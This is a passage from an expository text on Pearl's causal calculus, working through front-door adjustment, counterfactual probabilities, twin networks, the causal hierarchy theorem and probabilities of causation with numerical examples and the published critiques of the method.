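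P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x P(y | x, z) P(x).

This is back-door adjustment, with smoking as the variable to adjust for.

Task 3 starts with another sum:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Task 1 already removed the do-operator from P(z | do(x)). P(y | do(x), z) is harder because no rule removes its do(x) directly. Rule 2 fails because the path X ← U → Y is open. Rule 3 fails because, as in the barometer example, X is an ancestor of the evidence Z, so the arrow from U into X stays in the graph and the same path is open.

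Pearl gets around this by adding an action before removing one. After deleting the arrows into X and out of Z, no path joins Z and Y, so Rule 2 allows him to replace the observation z by the action do(z). With tar now set from outside, smoking has no way to affect cancer, and Rule 3 deletes do(x):

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)).

Task 2 has already expressed P(y | do(z)) in terms of observed quantities. Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

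P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The letter x′ runs over all values of X, whereas x is the value someone sets. The genotype doesn't appear in the formula.

### Smoking, tar and cancer in numbers

In an invented population of 1,000 people, half are smokers. Tar means heavy deposits in the lungs, which 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have.

| Smoker | Tar | People | Cancer cases | Share with cancer |
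|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| No | No | 450 | 45 | 0.1 |

Of the 500 smokers, 380 have cancer, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.76. Of the 500 non-smokers, 60 have it, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.12.

Task 1 gives the effect of smoking on tar straight from the data, as 0.9 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers. For task 2, average over smokers and non-smokers in their population shares:

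P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

Task 3 combines the two:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.52

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.28.

So smoking raises the chance of cancer by 24 percentage points, although the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers in the data differ by 64 points. The 24-point increase is the product of two effects. Smoking raises the chance of tar by 80 points, tar raises the chance of cancer by 30 points, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

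We can check the result against a model in which the genotype is visible. Suppose that all smokers carry the gene and no nonsmokers do. If everyone smoked, the carriers would keep their cancer rate of 0.76. The others would get tar at the smokers' rate but keep their own cancer risks with and without tar, so their cancer rate would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. The average of 0.76 and 0.28 is 0.52, which matches the formula's result. Many other assumptions about the gene would fit the same table, and they all give 0.52 because the effect is identifiable.

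The calculation also uses P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y when we set x and then observe z. If everybody smoked, 55% of the people with tar would have cancer. Among today's smokers with tar, 80% have cancer, because today's smokers are the people with the gene.

Statistics textbooks usually warn against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, such as tar. The warning is right about ordinary adjustment. Half the population has tar, so weighting the four risks in the usual way gives 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers, instead of 0.52 and 0.28. The front-door formula uses tar in two stages, each a valid adjustment for a different effect. Cox and Wermuth, two statisticians who commented on Pearl's paper, replied that the standard warning in experimental design concerns using covariates to improve precision and detect interactions. They agreed that researchers should pay more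 attention to variables between treatment and outcome.

### Longer derivations

The same moves work in the larger graph of the soil fumigation study. Farmers decide for themselves which plots to fumigate (X), and their decisions depend on last year's eelworm population. That population also affects the number of birds, which eat eelworms later in the season. Nobody counted last year's eelworms or the birds, but the researchers have eelworm counts from before treatment (Z₁), after treatment (Z₂) and at the end of the season (Z₃), as well as the yield of oats (Y).

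The chain rule splits the effect into four factors, and the do-operator is easily removed from three of them. Rule 3 turns P(z₁ | do(x)) into P(z₁), because fumigation can't affect the eelworm population that preceded it. Rule 2 turns P(z₂ | do(x), z₁) into P(z₂ | x, z₁). Rules 1 and 2 turn P(y | do(x), z₁, z₂, z₃) into P(y | x, z₂, z₃).

The difficult factor is P(z₃ | do(x), z₁, z₂), since last year's eelworms influence both the fumigation and, through the birds, the final count. The detour from task 3 works again. Rule 2 replaces the observation z₂ by an action, after which Rule 3 deletes do(x). The analyst then sums over what farmers actually did:

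P(z₃ | do(x), z₁, z₂) = P(z₃ | z₁, do(z₂)) = Σ_x′ P(z₃ | x′, z₁, z₂) P(x′ | z₁).

Multiplying the four factors and summing over the three counts gives the effect of fumigation on yield, with no reference to the birds or last year's eelworms. According to Pearl, this would not be possible if an unobserved factor affected both the final eelworm count and the yield.

The rules also reproduce Robins's formula for treatments at two times. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, a website run by Pearl, derived an instance of it in 2015 from an example that Wermuth and Cox had published in 2008. In the earlier HIV example, with CD4 count Z and survival Y, suppose that X₁ is random and that doctors choose X₂ by looking at X₁ and Z. Then

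P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂), z) P(z | do(x₁), do(x₂)).

Rule 2 turns both actions in P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂), z) into observations. Rule 3 deletes do(x₂) from P(z | do(x₁), do(x₂)) because the later treatment can't affect the earlier count, and Rule 2 then turns do(x₁) into x₁. The result is the G-formula, Σ_z P(y | x₁, z, x₂) P(z | x₁). It holds even if some unobserved aspect of a patient's health affects both the count and survival.

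Removing one do while keeping another is sometimes useful. Researchers cannot assign people a cholesterol level (X), but they can assign them a diet (Z) in a trial. If diet affects heart disease (Y) only through cholesterol, Rule 3 lets them add do(z), so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)). If cholesterol and heart disease also have no unobserved common cause, Rule 2 turns this into P(y | x, do(z)), which the researchers can estimate from the trial. Pearl notes that if there is such a cause, measuring a variable between cholesterol and heart disease may still make the calculation possible.

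### Objections to the assumptions

*Biometrika* printed Pearl's 1995 paper with comments from thirteen statisticians, philosophers and social scientists. Almost none of them disputed the mathematics, and Robins called the rules "path-breaking". The main disagreement was over how often researchers could defend the graphs that the rules require.

Cox and Wermuth doubted that researchers would often be able to use the front-door criterion. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the measured variable, and the unobserved cause of treatment and outcome must have no direct effect on that variable. They wrote that situations where one could assume this with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional". They made a similar point about the back-door criterion. Epidemiologists hesitate to call a risk factor a cause because they doubt that they have measured all the common causes, and drawing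 a graph doesn't remove that doubt.

The economist Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin gave reasons to doubt the smoking example. Smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where pollution adds to the tar in their lungs, and they may breathe more of other people's smoke. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 would then overstate the effect of smoking on tar. City living would also invalidate task 2, because smoking would be a collider between city living and the genotype, and adjusting for it would open a new path from tar to cancer.

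Imbens and Rubin also complained that the paper hid this assumption, because Pearl had written as though the only proviso was that smoking has no direct effect on cancer. Pearl apologised for the terse summary but denied that the graph hid anything. The graph visibly has no arc between smoking and tar, and he argued that every unconnected pair of variables should prompt the question of whether an arrow or arc is missing. This is a good defence of graphs as a way to state assumptions, but it doesn't answer Cox and Wermuth, since an analyst can state an assumption clearly and still have no grounds for it.

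The statistician David Freedman credited Pearl with a language in which researchers can state causal assumptions precisely. But he noted that the causal laws are "assumed rather than inferred from the data", and said that the next step must be to test them. In particular, the equations for the other variables have to stay the same when someone intervenes on X, and an observational study, in which nobody intervenes, can't show that they would.

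Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 people, there is no gene and smoking also causes cancer other than through tar. The graph then has an arrow X → Y and no unobserved common cause, so Rule 2 gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), and the effect of smoking is 64 points instead of 24. The table fits both graphs perfectly, and so would any other table of these three variables, because an unobserved gene can always produce the same data as a direct effect. No amount of data on smoking, tar and cancer can therefore show whether the effect is 24 or 64 points.

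Pearl had conceded much of this in the paper. He wrote that the basic limitation of his methods is that the results depend on the assumptions in the graph, which observational studies usually can't test. He added that some assumptions do have testable consequences, and that any causal conclusion from observational data needs causal assumptions of some kind. Stating them precisely at least lets other people argue about them or design experiments to check them.

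In his rejoinder, Pearl added two arguments. The first was that do(x) describes a hypothetical change that by definition affects only the equation for X, and that whether a real policy does the same is a separate question. The second was that science would get nowhere if every study had to retest all its assumptions. For example, a randomised trial had found that vitamin C doesn't prolong the lives of cancer patients. Later studies should be able to take that finding as given, which they can do in a graph by leaving out an arrow.

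The statistician Paul Rosenbaum used a real trial to show that a wrong graph can lead to a wrong conclusion. The Coronary Drug Project compared the drug clofibrate with a placebo. Of the patients assigned to clofibrate, 15% of those who took it regularly died within five years, compared with 25% of those who didn't. Rosenbaum drew the graph as assignment → amount taken → survival and concluded that Pearl's theorem would imply that the drug saved lives. But total mortality was about the same in the two groups, and among the patients on placebo, 15% of those who took their pills regularly died, compared with 28% of those who didn't.

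Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graph. Whatever makes patients take their pills may also affect their survival, so the graph should have an arc between the amount taken and survival. With the arc, the effect isn't identifiable, so the rules can't be used to compute it. He added that Rosenbaum's graph implies an independence that the trial's data contradict. Researchers could see the mistake partly because the trial had a placebo group, which an observational study of clofibrate would have lacked.

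## Counterfactual probabilities in structural models, 1994–2000

Statisticians had a notation for counterfactuals decades before Pearl introduced the do-operator. Jerzy Neyman devised potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. In their framework, each patient has one outcome with a treatment, Y₁, and another without it, Y₀. Nobody can observe both for the same patient, so Wang and colleagues describe causal inference here as a missing-data problem.

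Neyman and Rubin started from potential outcomes and stated assumptions directly about them. In a structural causal model, the analyst calculates these outcomes by replacing the equation for X with X = x and solving for Y. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, points out that this makes consistency, an assumption in the older framework, a theorem. Consistency means that a person who chooses treatment x has the same outcome as if an experimenter had assigned it. It must hold in a structural model because setting X to the value its equation already gives can't change the solution.

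### The three-step computation

Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Counterfactual Queries*, showed how to get the probability of a counterfactual from such a model:

P(Y_x = y | evidence) = Σ P(u | evidence), summed over the background states u in which Y_x(u) = y.

The evidence can be any facts about the actual world. It can include the actual values of X and Y, or of a variable that X affects, as in P(Y_x = y | z) when z is a level of skill. Pearl's 1999 paper divides the calculation into three steps:

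1. Abduction: use the evidence to update P(u) to P(u | evidence).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Prediction (Pearl's word was "deduction"): use the altered equations and the updated probabilities to find the probability that Y = y.

Leaving out the first step gives P(y | do(x)).

The steps apply to the earlier bet on a coin flip, in which a player calls heads and loses. Let X = 1 mean that the player calls heads, U = 1 that the coin lands heads, and Y = 1 that the player wins, which happens if X = U. In step 1, the evidence gives U = 0. Step 2 changes the call to tails, X = 0. In step 3, X equals U, so the player wins. Hence P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) = 1.

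The calculation is the same whether the toss comes before or after the call. The statistician Philip Dawid objected that if the toss comes second, speaking a different word might disturb the coin's flight. Pearl answered by imagining the coin in a distant room, tossed so soon after the call that not even light could get there in time. This rules out such a disturbance in the example, but in general the analyst has to assume that X doesn't affect the background factors.

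Evidence usually leaves more than one background state possible, so Bareinboim and colleagues add up the probabilities of the background states that fit it. They do this for the invented population where a drug helps only people with a natural resistance to a disease, to find the chance that a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. People who went untreated and died make up 48.3% of the population, and people who went untreated and died despite having resistance make up 1.05% of the population. Step 1 therefore lowers such a patient's chance of resistance from 25%, the rate in the whole population, to 1.05/48.3 = 2.2%. Only resistant people survive with the drug, so steps 2 and 3 give a 2.2% chance that the patient would have survived.

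By the same calculation, 11% of the people who went untreated and survived would also have survived if their doctors had given them the drug, and 89% would have died. The drug would do harm if everyone took it, but these doctors were mostly right about whom to leave untreated.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a different account of counterfactuals, in which "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, the most similar world would seem to be one in which the mechanism failed and nothing much happened. Lewis responded with a detailed ranking of kinds of similarity. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, argues that people may judge similarity differently, which makes it hard to explain why they understand causal statements so uniformly.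 A structural model avoids such judgments by keeping the background factors fixed, although people can still disagree about its equations.

The structural method is less general, because a supposition has to set particular variables to particular values. Pearl acknowledged in 1999 that the method can't handle "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots", which doesn't specify whether both composers would be French or both Italian.

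### The twin network

The first step is cumbersome in a model with many background factors. Independent factors can become dependent once we learn about their common effects, so the analyst has to track all their combinations. Balke and Pearl avoided this with a twin network, which shows the actual world and the supposed world in a single graph. The graph contains two copies of each observed variable, one per world, and a single copy of each background factor, with arrows into both worlds.

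In the coin bet, the actual world has X → Y and the supposed world has X* → Y*. The coin U has arrows to both Y and Y*. The analyst deletes any arrows into X*, sets X* = 0, and conditions on X = 1 and Y = 0. The probability that Y* = 1 is then an ordinary conditional probability, which any standard algorithm for such networks can calculate. The evidence affects this probability only through the coin. The textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning* notes that variables X can't affect have the same value in both worlds, so they don't need a second copy.

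A twin network is larger than the original and has more connections, which might make it much slower to work with. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proved a limit on the extra computation. A common type of algorithm removes variables one at a time, connecting each variable's neighbours to one another as it does so. A variable and its neighbours at the time of removal form a cluster, and the running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. The treewidth of a network is one less than the size of the largest cluster, using the order of removal that makes that cluster as small as possible.

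The largest cluster in a network of treewidth w contains w + 1 variables. Han and colleagues remove the twin network's variables in the same order as the original's, each followed by its copy. They show that every cluster then contains at most the members of an original cluster and their copies, which is 2(w + 1) variables. The twin network's treewidth is therefore at most 2w + 1, and its running time is at most roughly the square of the original's. Some networks reach this limit, but on random models the treewidth increased by less on average.

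This result requires a fully specified model, with every equation and the probabilities of all the background factors. An engineer may have such a model for a circuit. For example, Han and colleagues consider a small adding circuit that gives the wrong output for one pair of inputs, and ask whether it would give the right output for another. Without the equations, the counterfactual question may have no unique answer.

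### Two games with the same probabilities

Suppose a lottery organiser also asks players to call heads or tails, but ignores the call and pays the prize whenever the coin lands heads. Players call heads half the time. The table compares this lottery with the coin bet, and each row has probability 1/4.

| Call | Coin | Bet: result | Bet: result with the other call | Lottery: result | Lottery: result with the other call |
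|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Win | Lose | Win | Win |
| Heads | Tails | Lose | Win | Lose | Lose |
| Tails | Heads | Lose | Win | Win | Win |
| Tails | Tails | Win | Lose | Lose | Lose |

In both games, half of the players win, whichever side they call. The chance of winning would also be 0.5 if everyone were made to call heads, or everyone tails. An observer who sees only calls and results can't distinguish the games, even with unlimited experiments. But a player who called heads and lost would have won the bet by calling tails, and would still have lost the lottery. The counterfactual probability P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) is therefore 1 in the bet and 0 in the lottery.

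Both games fit the graph X → Y, because an arrow allows for an effect but doesn't require one. So a causal graph does not determine counterfactual probabilities, even when combined with all the observational and interventional probabilities. An observer who could also see the coin would soon work out the rule for paying the prize, which gives the equation for Y.

Balke and Pearl (1994) explain in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that if X and Y each have two values, background factors can produce only four kinds of case, however many factors there are. In a game, these are rounds that the player wins with either call, with neither, only with heads, or only with tails. The bet consists of heads-only and tails-only rounds in equal numbers, and the lottery consists of either-call and neither-call rounds in equal numbers. The shares of the four kinds add up to one, so three numbers are needed to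 determine them. An experiment provides only two, the chance of winning with heads and the chance of winning with tails.

Sometimes the range of possible answers is narrow. In an example from the same paper, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she doesn't. Tonight neither is there. How likely is it that Bob would have come if Ann had? If he misses Ann's parties only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because he would be there tonight if he were angry. If he misses them because he is ill or has work to finish, Balke and Pearl's answer is 90%. But if illness would keep him at home whether or not Ann went, his absence tonight is slight evidence that he is ill, and the answer is 89%, the lowest value consistent with the two attendance rates.

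An extra assumption can produce a single answer. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) assumes that a variable's responses to different values of its causes are independent. What Bob would do if Ann came would then give no information about what he would do if she didn't, and the answer would be exactly 90%. The paper acknowledges that this assumption isn't always appropriate, since a hidden factor may affect both responses. The coin is such a factor in both games, where assuming independence would wrongly give a probability of 0.5 that the losing player would have won with the other call.

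Counting the cases of each type also helps answer some questions about interventions. In some trials, not all patients follow their assignment. Balke and Pearl classified the patients in such trials by how they would respond to the assignment and to the treatment, and derived upper and lower bounds on the treatment's effect, even though the effect isn't identifiable. The bounds hold regardless of how compliance and recovery are related.

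### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of what the two games illustrate. They say that, for a given model, a higher level of questions "collapses" to a lower one if the lower-level answers settle all the higher-level ones, meaning that every model with the same observed variables and the same lower-level probabilities also has the same higher-level probabilities. The counterfactual level doesn't collapse for the coin bet, because the lottery matches it on every observational and interventional probability but differs on counterfactual ones.

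In some models, experimental results determine every counterfactual probability. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X. An experiment that sets X then shows that Y always takes the value X was set to. Every individual must respond in the same way, so the experiment answers every counterfactual question about X and Y.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, such cases have measure zero. To define this measure, Bareinboim and colleagues treat models with identical counterfactual probabilities as one and represent each as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space has probability 0 of having a collapse. The theorem covers models without loops that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. The qualification "almost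 always" applies only to the counterfactual level, because the interventional level never collapses to the observational one.

Exceptions can matter in practice even though they have measure zero, since people often build machines to be deterministic. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the difference between the models' counterfactual probabilities. The general proof changes how a small fraction of cases respond while leaving all observational and interventional probabilities the same. In the drug example, the rival model changes the share of patients who would survive with or without high blood pressure by only half a percentage point, but in the coin games the difference is as large as possible.

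The theorem also compares a model with all other models of the same variables, regardless of their graphs, so it does not show which assumptions are enough to infer higher-level probabilities from lower-level ones.

### Probabilities of causation

Lawyers and epidemiologists often ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. In 1989 Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland defined a "probability of causation" for such cases. Pearl calls it the probability of necessity, PN. If X = 1 means exposure and Y = 1 illness, then

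PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

This is the share of people who were exposed and fell ill who would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, concerns the whole population:

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0).

This is the share of people who would fall ill if exposed and stay healthy if not.

In one of Pearl's examples, a court orders an execution with probability one half. If it does, a captain signals to two perfect marksmen, and both shoot. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for the first marksman's shot is 0.5, because his shot decides whether the prisoner dies only when there is no order and the second marksman holds fire. The probability of necessity (PN) is 0. If the first marksman shot and the prisoner died, the court must have ordered the execution, so the second marksman's bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway.

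Dawid doubted that it makes sense to assign a joint probability to Y₁ and Y₀, a person's outcomes with and without treatment, since nobody can observe both. Pearl replied that in a structural model the same background state u determines both, so the joint probability of a pair of values is the total probability of the states that produce that pair. This gives a definite meaning to the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the outcome would occur with treatment and not without it. An experiment still can't count the people for whom this is true, because it observes each person either with treatment or without it.

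An experiment can narrow down the possible values. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, a follow-up with the same main title, give these bounds:

max[0, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y₁ = 1), P(Y₀ = 0)].

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of people who would fall ill if exposed and stay healthy if not. It can't exceed the share who would fall ill if exposed or the share who would stay healthy if not. For the lower bound, suppose 30% of people would fall ill if everyone were exposed and 10% would if nobody were. Then at least 20% would fall ill if exposed but not otherwise.

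In both coin games P(Y₁ = 1) and P(Y₀ = 1) are 0.5, so the bounds on PNS are 0 and 0.5. In the bet, calling heads wins and calling tails loses whenever the coin lands heads, so PNS is 0.5, the upper bound. In the lottery PNS is 0, the lower bound. These experimental results therefore can't support tighter bounds. PN differs even more between the games. For a player who called heads and won, it is 1 in the bet and 0 in the lottery.

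The bounds meet if the exposure never prevents the illness in anyone, an assumption known as monotonicity. PNS then equals P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1).

### Evidence in court

Combining experimental and observational data can reveal more than either alone. Pearl illustrated this with a hypothetical lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 not given it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug is almost harmless. In an observational study, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it.

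The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. In the observational study, the people who avoided the drug and died already make up 28 of 2,000 patients, which is also 1.4%. This leaves no deaths for the people who chose the drug, had they gone without it. So both of the drug users who died would have lived, and PN is 1. Pearl's derivation assumed that the drug never prevents a death, but Tian and Pearl showed that his formula gives a lower bound even without this assumption:

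PN ≥ [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1.

Pearl's answer ignores sampling error, and a real court could conclude very little from so few deaths. The standard error of the trial's 1.4% is almost 0.4 percentage points, while only 0.1% of patients chose the drug and died.

Pearl also used real figures on children in southern Utah and fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure, so the risk was 1.6 times as high in the first group. If exposure and leukaemia have no common cause, and radiation never prevented a death from leukaemia, then PN = 1 − 1/1.6, or about 37.5%. Robins and Greenland questioned the second assumption, because doctors use radiation to treat cancer. Without that assumption, 37.5% is a lower bound, and the upper bound is 100%.

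Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of an illness before accepting that it "more probably than not" caused the illness. Tian and Pearl show that without confounding, a risk ratio above two guarantees a PN above 50%. But PN may still exceed 50% when the ratio is below two, as the Utah bounds illustrate, so the courts' rule can reject claims that meet the legal standard.

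David Freedman and Philip Stark objected to applying population figures to an individual at all, because the figures can't reflect everything particular to the plaintiff. Tian and Pearl replied that if everything were taken into account, PN would always be 0 or 1. In their view, the legal standard requires a judgment based on the most specific features for which reliable data exist. Unlike the average effect in a trial, PN at least takes into account that the plaintiff was exposed and fell ill. But Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, warn that even good data and very strong assumptions generally leave a range of possible values for PN, and that imperfect data add statistical uncertainty to this range.

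## Evidence observed after the intervention and evidence observed before it, 2000–2015

In the court cases, the evidence was the person's own treatment and outcome. Evidence can also be a third variable Z, and if X affects Z, the analyst has to decide whether it means the value Z has now or the value it would have after the intervention. In terms of potential responses, the two probabilities are

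P(y | do(x), z) = P(Y_x = y | Z_x = z)

P(Y_x = y | z) = P(Y_x = y | Z = z).

Both concern the same outcome, Y_x, and they differ only in the subscript on Z.

Pearl's do-notation hides the subscript on Z because it doesn't rename variables after an intervention. Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, point out that the meaning of a letter in this notation depends on the equations around it. After do(x), Z refers to skill in the altered model but is still written Z. In potential outcomes notation, a variable gets a new name if the intervention affects it. Shpitser and colleagues rewrite Pearl's three rules in this notation, so that Rule 1, for example, becomes P(Y_x | Z_x, W_x) = P(Y_x | W_x). The subscripts show that all the evidence in the rules comes from after the intervention.

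They also draw a separate graph for each intervention, splitting X into two nodes. One node is the value X would have had naturally and keeps the arrows into X, while the other is the imposed value x and keeps the arrows out of X. For schooling, skill and salary, this gives an isolated node X and a chain x → Z_x → Y_x. The graph does not include the skill people have today.

### When the two probabilities agree

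Suppose the graph has no directed path from X to Z. The value of Z then depends only on background factors and on the equations for Z and its ancestors. X is not among these ancestors, so replacing its equation changes nothing, and Z_x(u) = Z(u) for every individual u. The conditions Z_x = z and Z = z therefore select exactly the same people, and

P(Y_x = y | Z_x = z) = P(Y_x = y, Z_x = z) / P(Z_x = z) = P(Y_x = y, Z = z) / P(Z = z) = P(Y_x = y | Z = z).

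Shpitser and colleagues call the fact behind this proof causal irrelevance. It is stronger than the corresponding case of Rule 3, which only makes the probabilities of Z_x and Z equal. Equal probabilities would not be enough for the proof. In the coin bet, the probability of winning is one half whichever side a player calls, but calling the other side would reverse every player's result.

The proof shows that the two probabilities are equal, but not that anyone can compute them. If an unobserved factor affects both X and Y, the data may not be enough to determine either probability.

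Pearl's 2015 column gives a condition under which both equal P(y | x, z), which observational data do provide. The condition is that Z satisfies the back-door criterion. Treatment is then independent of the potential response among people with the same Z, so

P(Y_x = y | z) = P(Y_x = y | x, z) = P(y | x, z).

The last step uses consistency, since the observed outcome is Y_x for people who in fact have X = x. Rule 2 gives the same result for the do-expression.

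*Counterfactuals and Their Applications*, a chapter of the textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, explains why the back-door criterion guarantees this independence. When X is held at x, Y varies only with other variables that affect it, either directly or through the variables between X and Y. A set that blocks every back-door path from X to Y also blocks every path from X to those other variables, so X gives no further information about Y_x once the set is known.

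The usual criterion excludes every descendant of X, but Pearl's column uses an extended version that allows some of them, citing Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2010), *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*. Suppose that schooling makes people more likely to be invited to class reunions, and that the invitations don't affect skill or salary. Let Z be an invitation, and assume that schooling, invitations and salary have no unobserved common causes. The people with invitations today differ from those who would have them if everyone had gone to school, but not in anything that affects what they would earn with schooling. Both probabilities therefore equal P(y | x), even though X affects Z.

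### Schooling, skill and salary in numbers

Skill is different because it affects salary. Let X = 1 mean a person went to school, Z = 1 that the person has high skill, and Y = 1 that the person earns a high salary. The graph is X → Z → Y, with no two-headed arcs. In an invented population, half the people went to school. Of those who went, 70% have high skill, as do 20% of those who didn't. Of people with high skill, 80% earn a high salary, compared with 30% of people with low skill.

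The do-expression is easy to compute. Rule 2 applies, and salary depends only on skill, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), Z = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = 0) = 0.30.

If everyone went to school, 30% of those who still had low skill would earn a high salary. The share is also 30% under do(X = 0), where no one goes to school.

The counterfactual question is how many people with low skill today would earn a high salary if they had gone to school. To answer it, we need to know how each person's skill responds to schooling. A person's skill can respond in four ways, and the two models in the table divide the population among these four types differently.

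| Type | Skill with schooling | Skill without schooling | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always skilled | High | High | 20% | 0% |
| Skilled only with schooling | High | Low | 50% | 70% |
| Skilled only without schooling | Low | High | 0% | 20% |
| Never skilled | Low | Low | 30% | 10% |

In Model A, schooling never lowers anyone's skill. In Model B, it lowers some people's skill, perhaps because they learn better on the job and schooling takes time away from work. In both models, 70% of people would have high skill with schooling and 20% without it. The models therefore give the same observational probabilities and the same results for every experiment that sets schooling, skill or both.

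Now take 1,000 people, with half of each type having gone to school. In both models 550 of them have low skill today, but the types differ:

| Type | Low skill today, Model A | Low skill today, Model B | Skill had they all gone to school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled only with schooling | 250 | 350 | High |
| Skilled only without schooling | 0 | 100 | Low |
| Never skilled | 300 | 100 | Low |
| Total | 550 | 550 | |

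In Model A, if all 550 had gone to school, 250 would have high skill and 300 low skill. Then 0.8 × 250 + 0.3 × 300 = 290 would earn a high salary, so P(Y₁ = 1 | Z = 0) = 290/550 ≈ 0.527. In Model B, 350 would have high skill and 200 low skill, so 0.8 × 350 + 0.3 × 200 = 340 would earn a high salary, and the probability is 340/550 ≈ 0.618.

These are the lowest and highest values that fit the data, because the share of people who are always skilled must be between 0% and 20%. Even the lowest is far above 0.30, the value of the do-expression, which leaves out the people whom schooling would have moved out of the low-skilled group.

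Pearl splits the counterfactual into a part that the data determine and a part that they don't:

P(Y_x = y | z) = P(y | x, z) P(x | z) + Σ_x′ P(Y_x = y | x′, z) P(x′ | z),

where x′ runs over the values of X other than x. Of the 550 people with low skill, 150 did go to school. What they would earn with schooling is what they earn now, and 30% of them have a high salary. The other 400 did not go to school. With schooling, 61% of them would earn a high salary in Model A and 74% in Model B.

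Calculating the effect of schooling on the low-skilled group also requires the probability without schooling. In Model A, all 550 people would have low skill without schooling, so P(Y₀ = 1 | Z = 0) is 0.30. In Model B, 100 of them would have high skill, which raises the probability to 0.391. The effect is 0.227 in both models, but they agree only because exactly half the population went to school. If only 20% had gone, the effect would be 0.286 in Model A and 0.371 in Model B. The difference between the two do-expressions is zero in every case.

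### Why people with equal skill are not alike

Schooling can affect the salaries of people at a given skill level even when employers pay for skill alone. *Counterfactuals and Their Applications* explains this with the graph. A person's salary after x years of schooling, Y_x, depends on U_Z, the background factors that affect skill, such as aptitude and work experience. Skill is a collider between schooling and these factors, X → Z ← U_Z, so conditioning on skill makes schooling and the background factors dependent.

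In Model A, all 150 low-skilled people who went to school are of the type that never becomes skilled. Of the 400 who didn't go, 250 would have become skilled if they had. So among low-skilled people, knowing whether someone went to school doesn't help predict their actual salary, but it does help predict the salary they would have had with schooling.

The chapter also includes a linear version, which yields a formula. Let Z = aX + U_Z and Y = bZ, where X and U_Z are independent and both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If we set X to x and then observe skill z, the average salary is bz, whatever x is. But people whose skill is z today would on average have earned

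abx + bz/(1 + a²)

with schooling x. The first term is the return on schooling. The second term is smaller than bz because high skill today is partly a result of the schooling these people actually had, which the supposition replaces. If a = 1, half of any skill above the average comes, on average, from the background factors, and only that half carries over.

The do-expression can be undefined even when the counterfactual has a clear value. In another of the chapter's examples, a person's skill level starts at 0, work experience adds 1, and college adds *a*. Suppose *a* is 2. People at level 1 then have experience but no college, and would have reached level 3 with college. After everyone has gone to college, however, all skill levels are 2 or 3, so nobody is at level 1 and the average salary at that level is undefined. The authors acknowledge this in a footnote and ask the reader to imagine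 a small error term that makes level 1 possible.

Confusing the two kinds of evidence can reverse a conclusion. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, considers two analysts who assess whether an employer evaluates job applicants fairly. Let X be gender, with 1 for men and 0 for women, Z work experience, and Y the applicant's score:

Z = aX + U_Z

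Y = Z + bX + U_Y.

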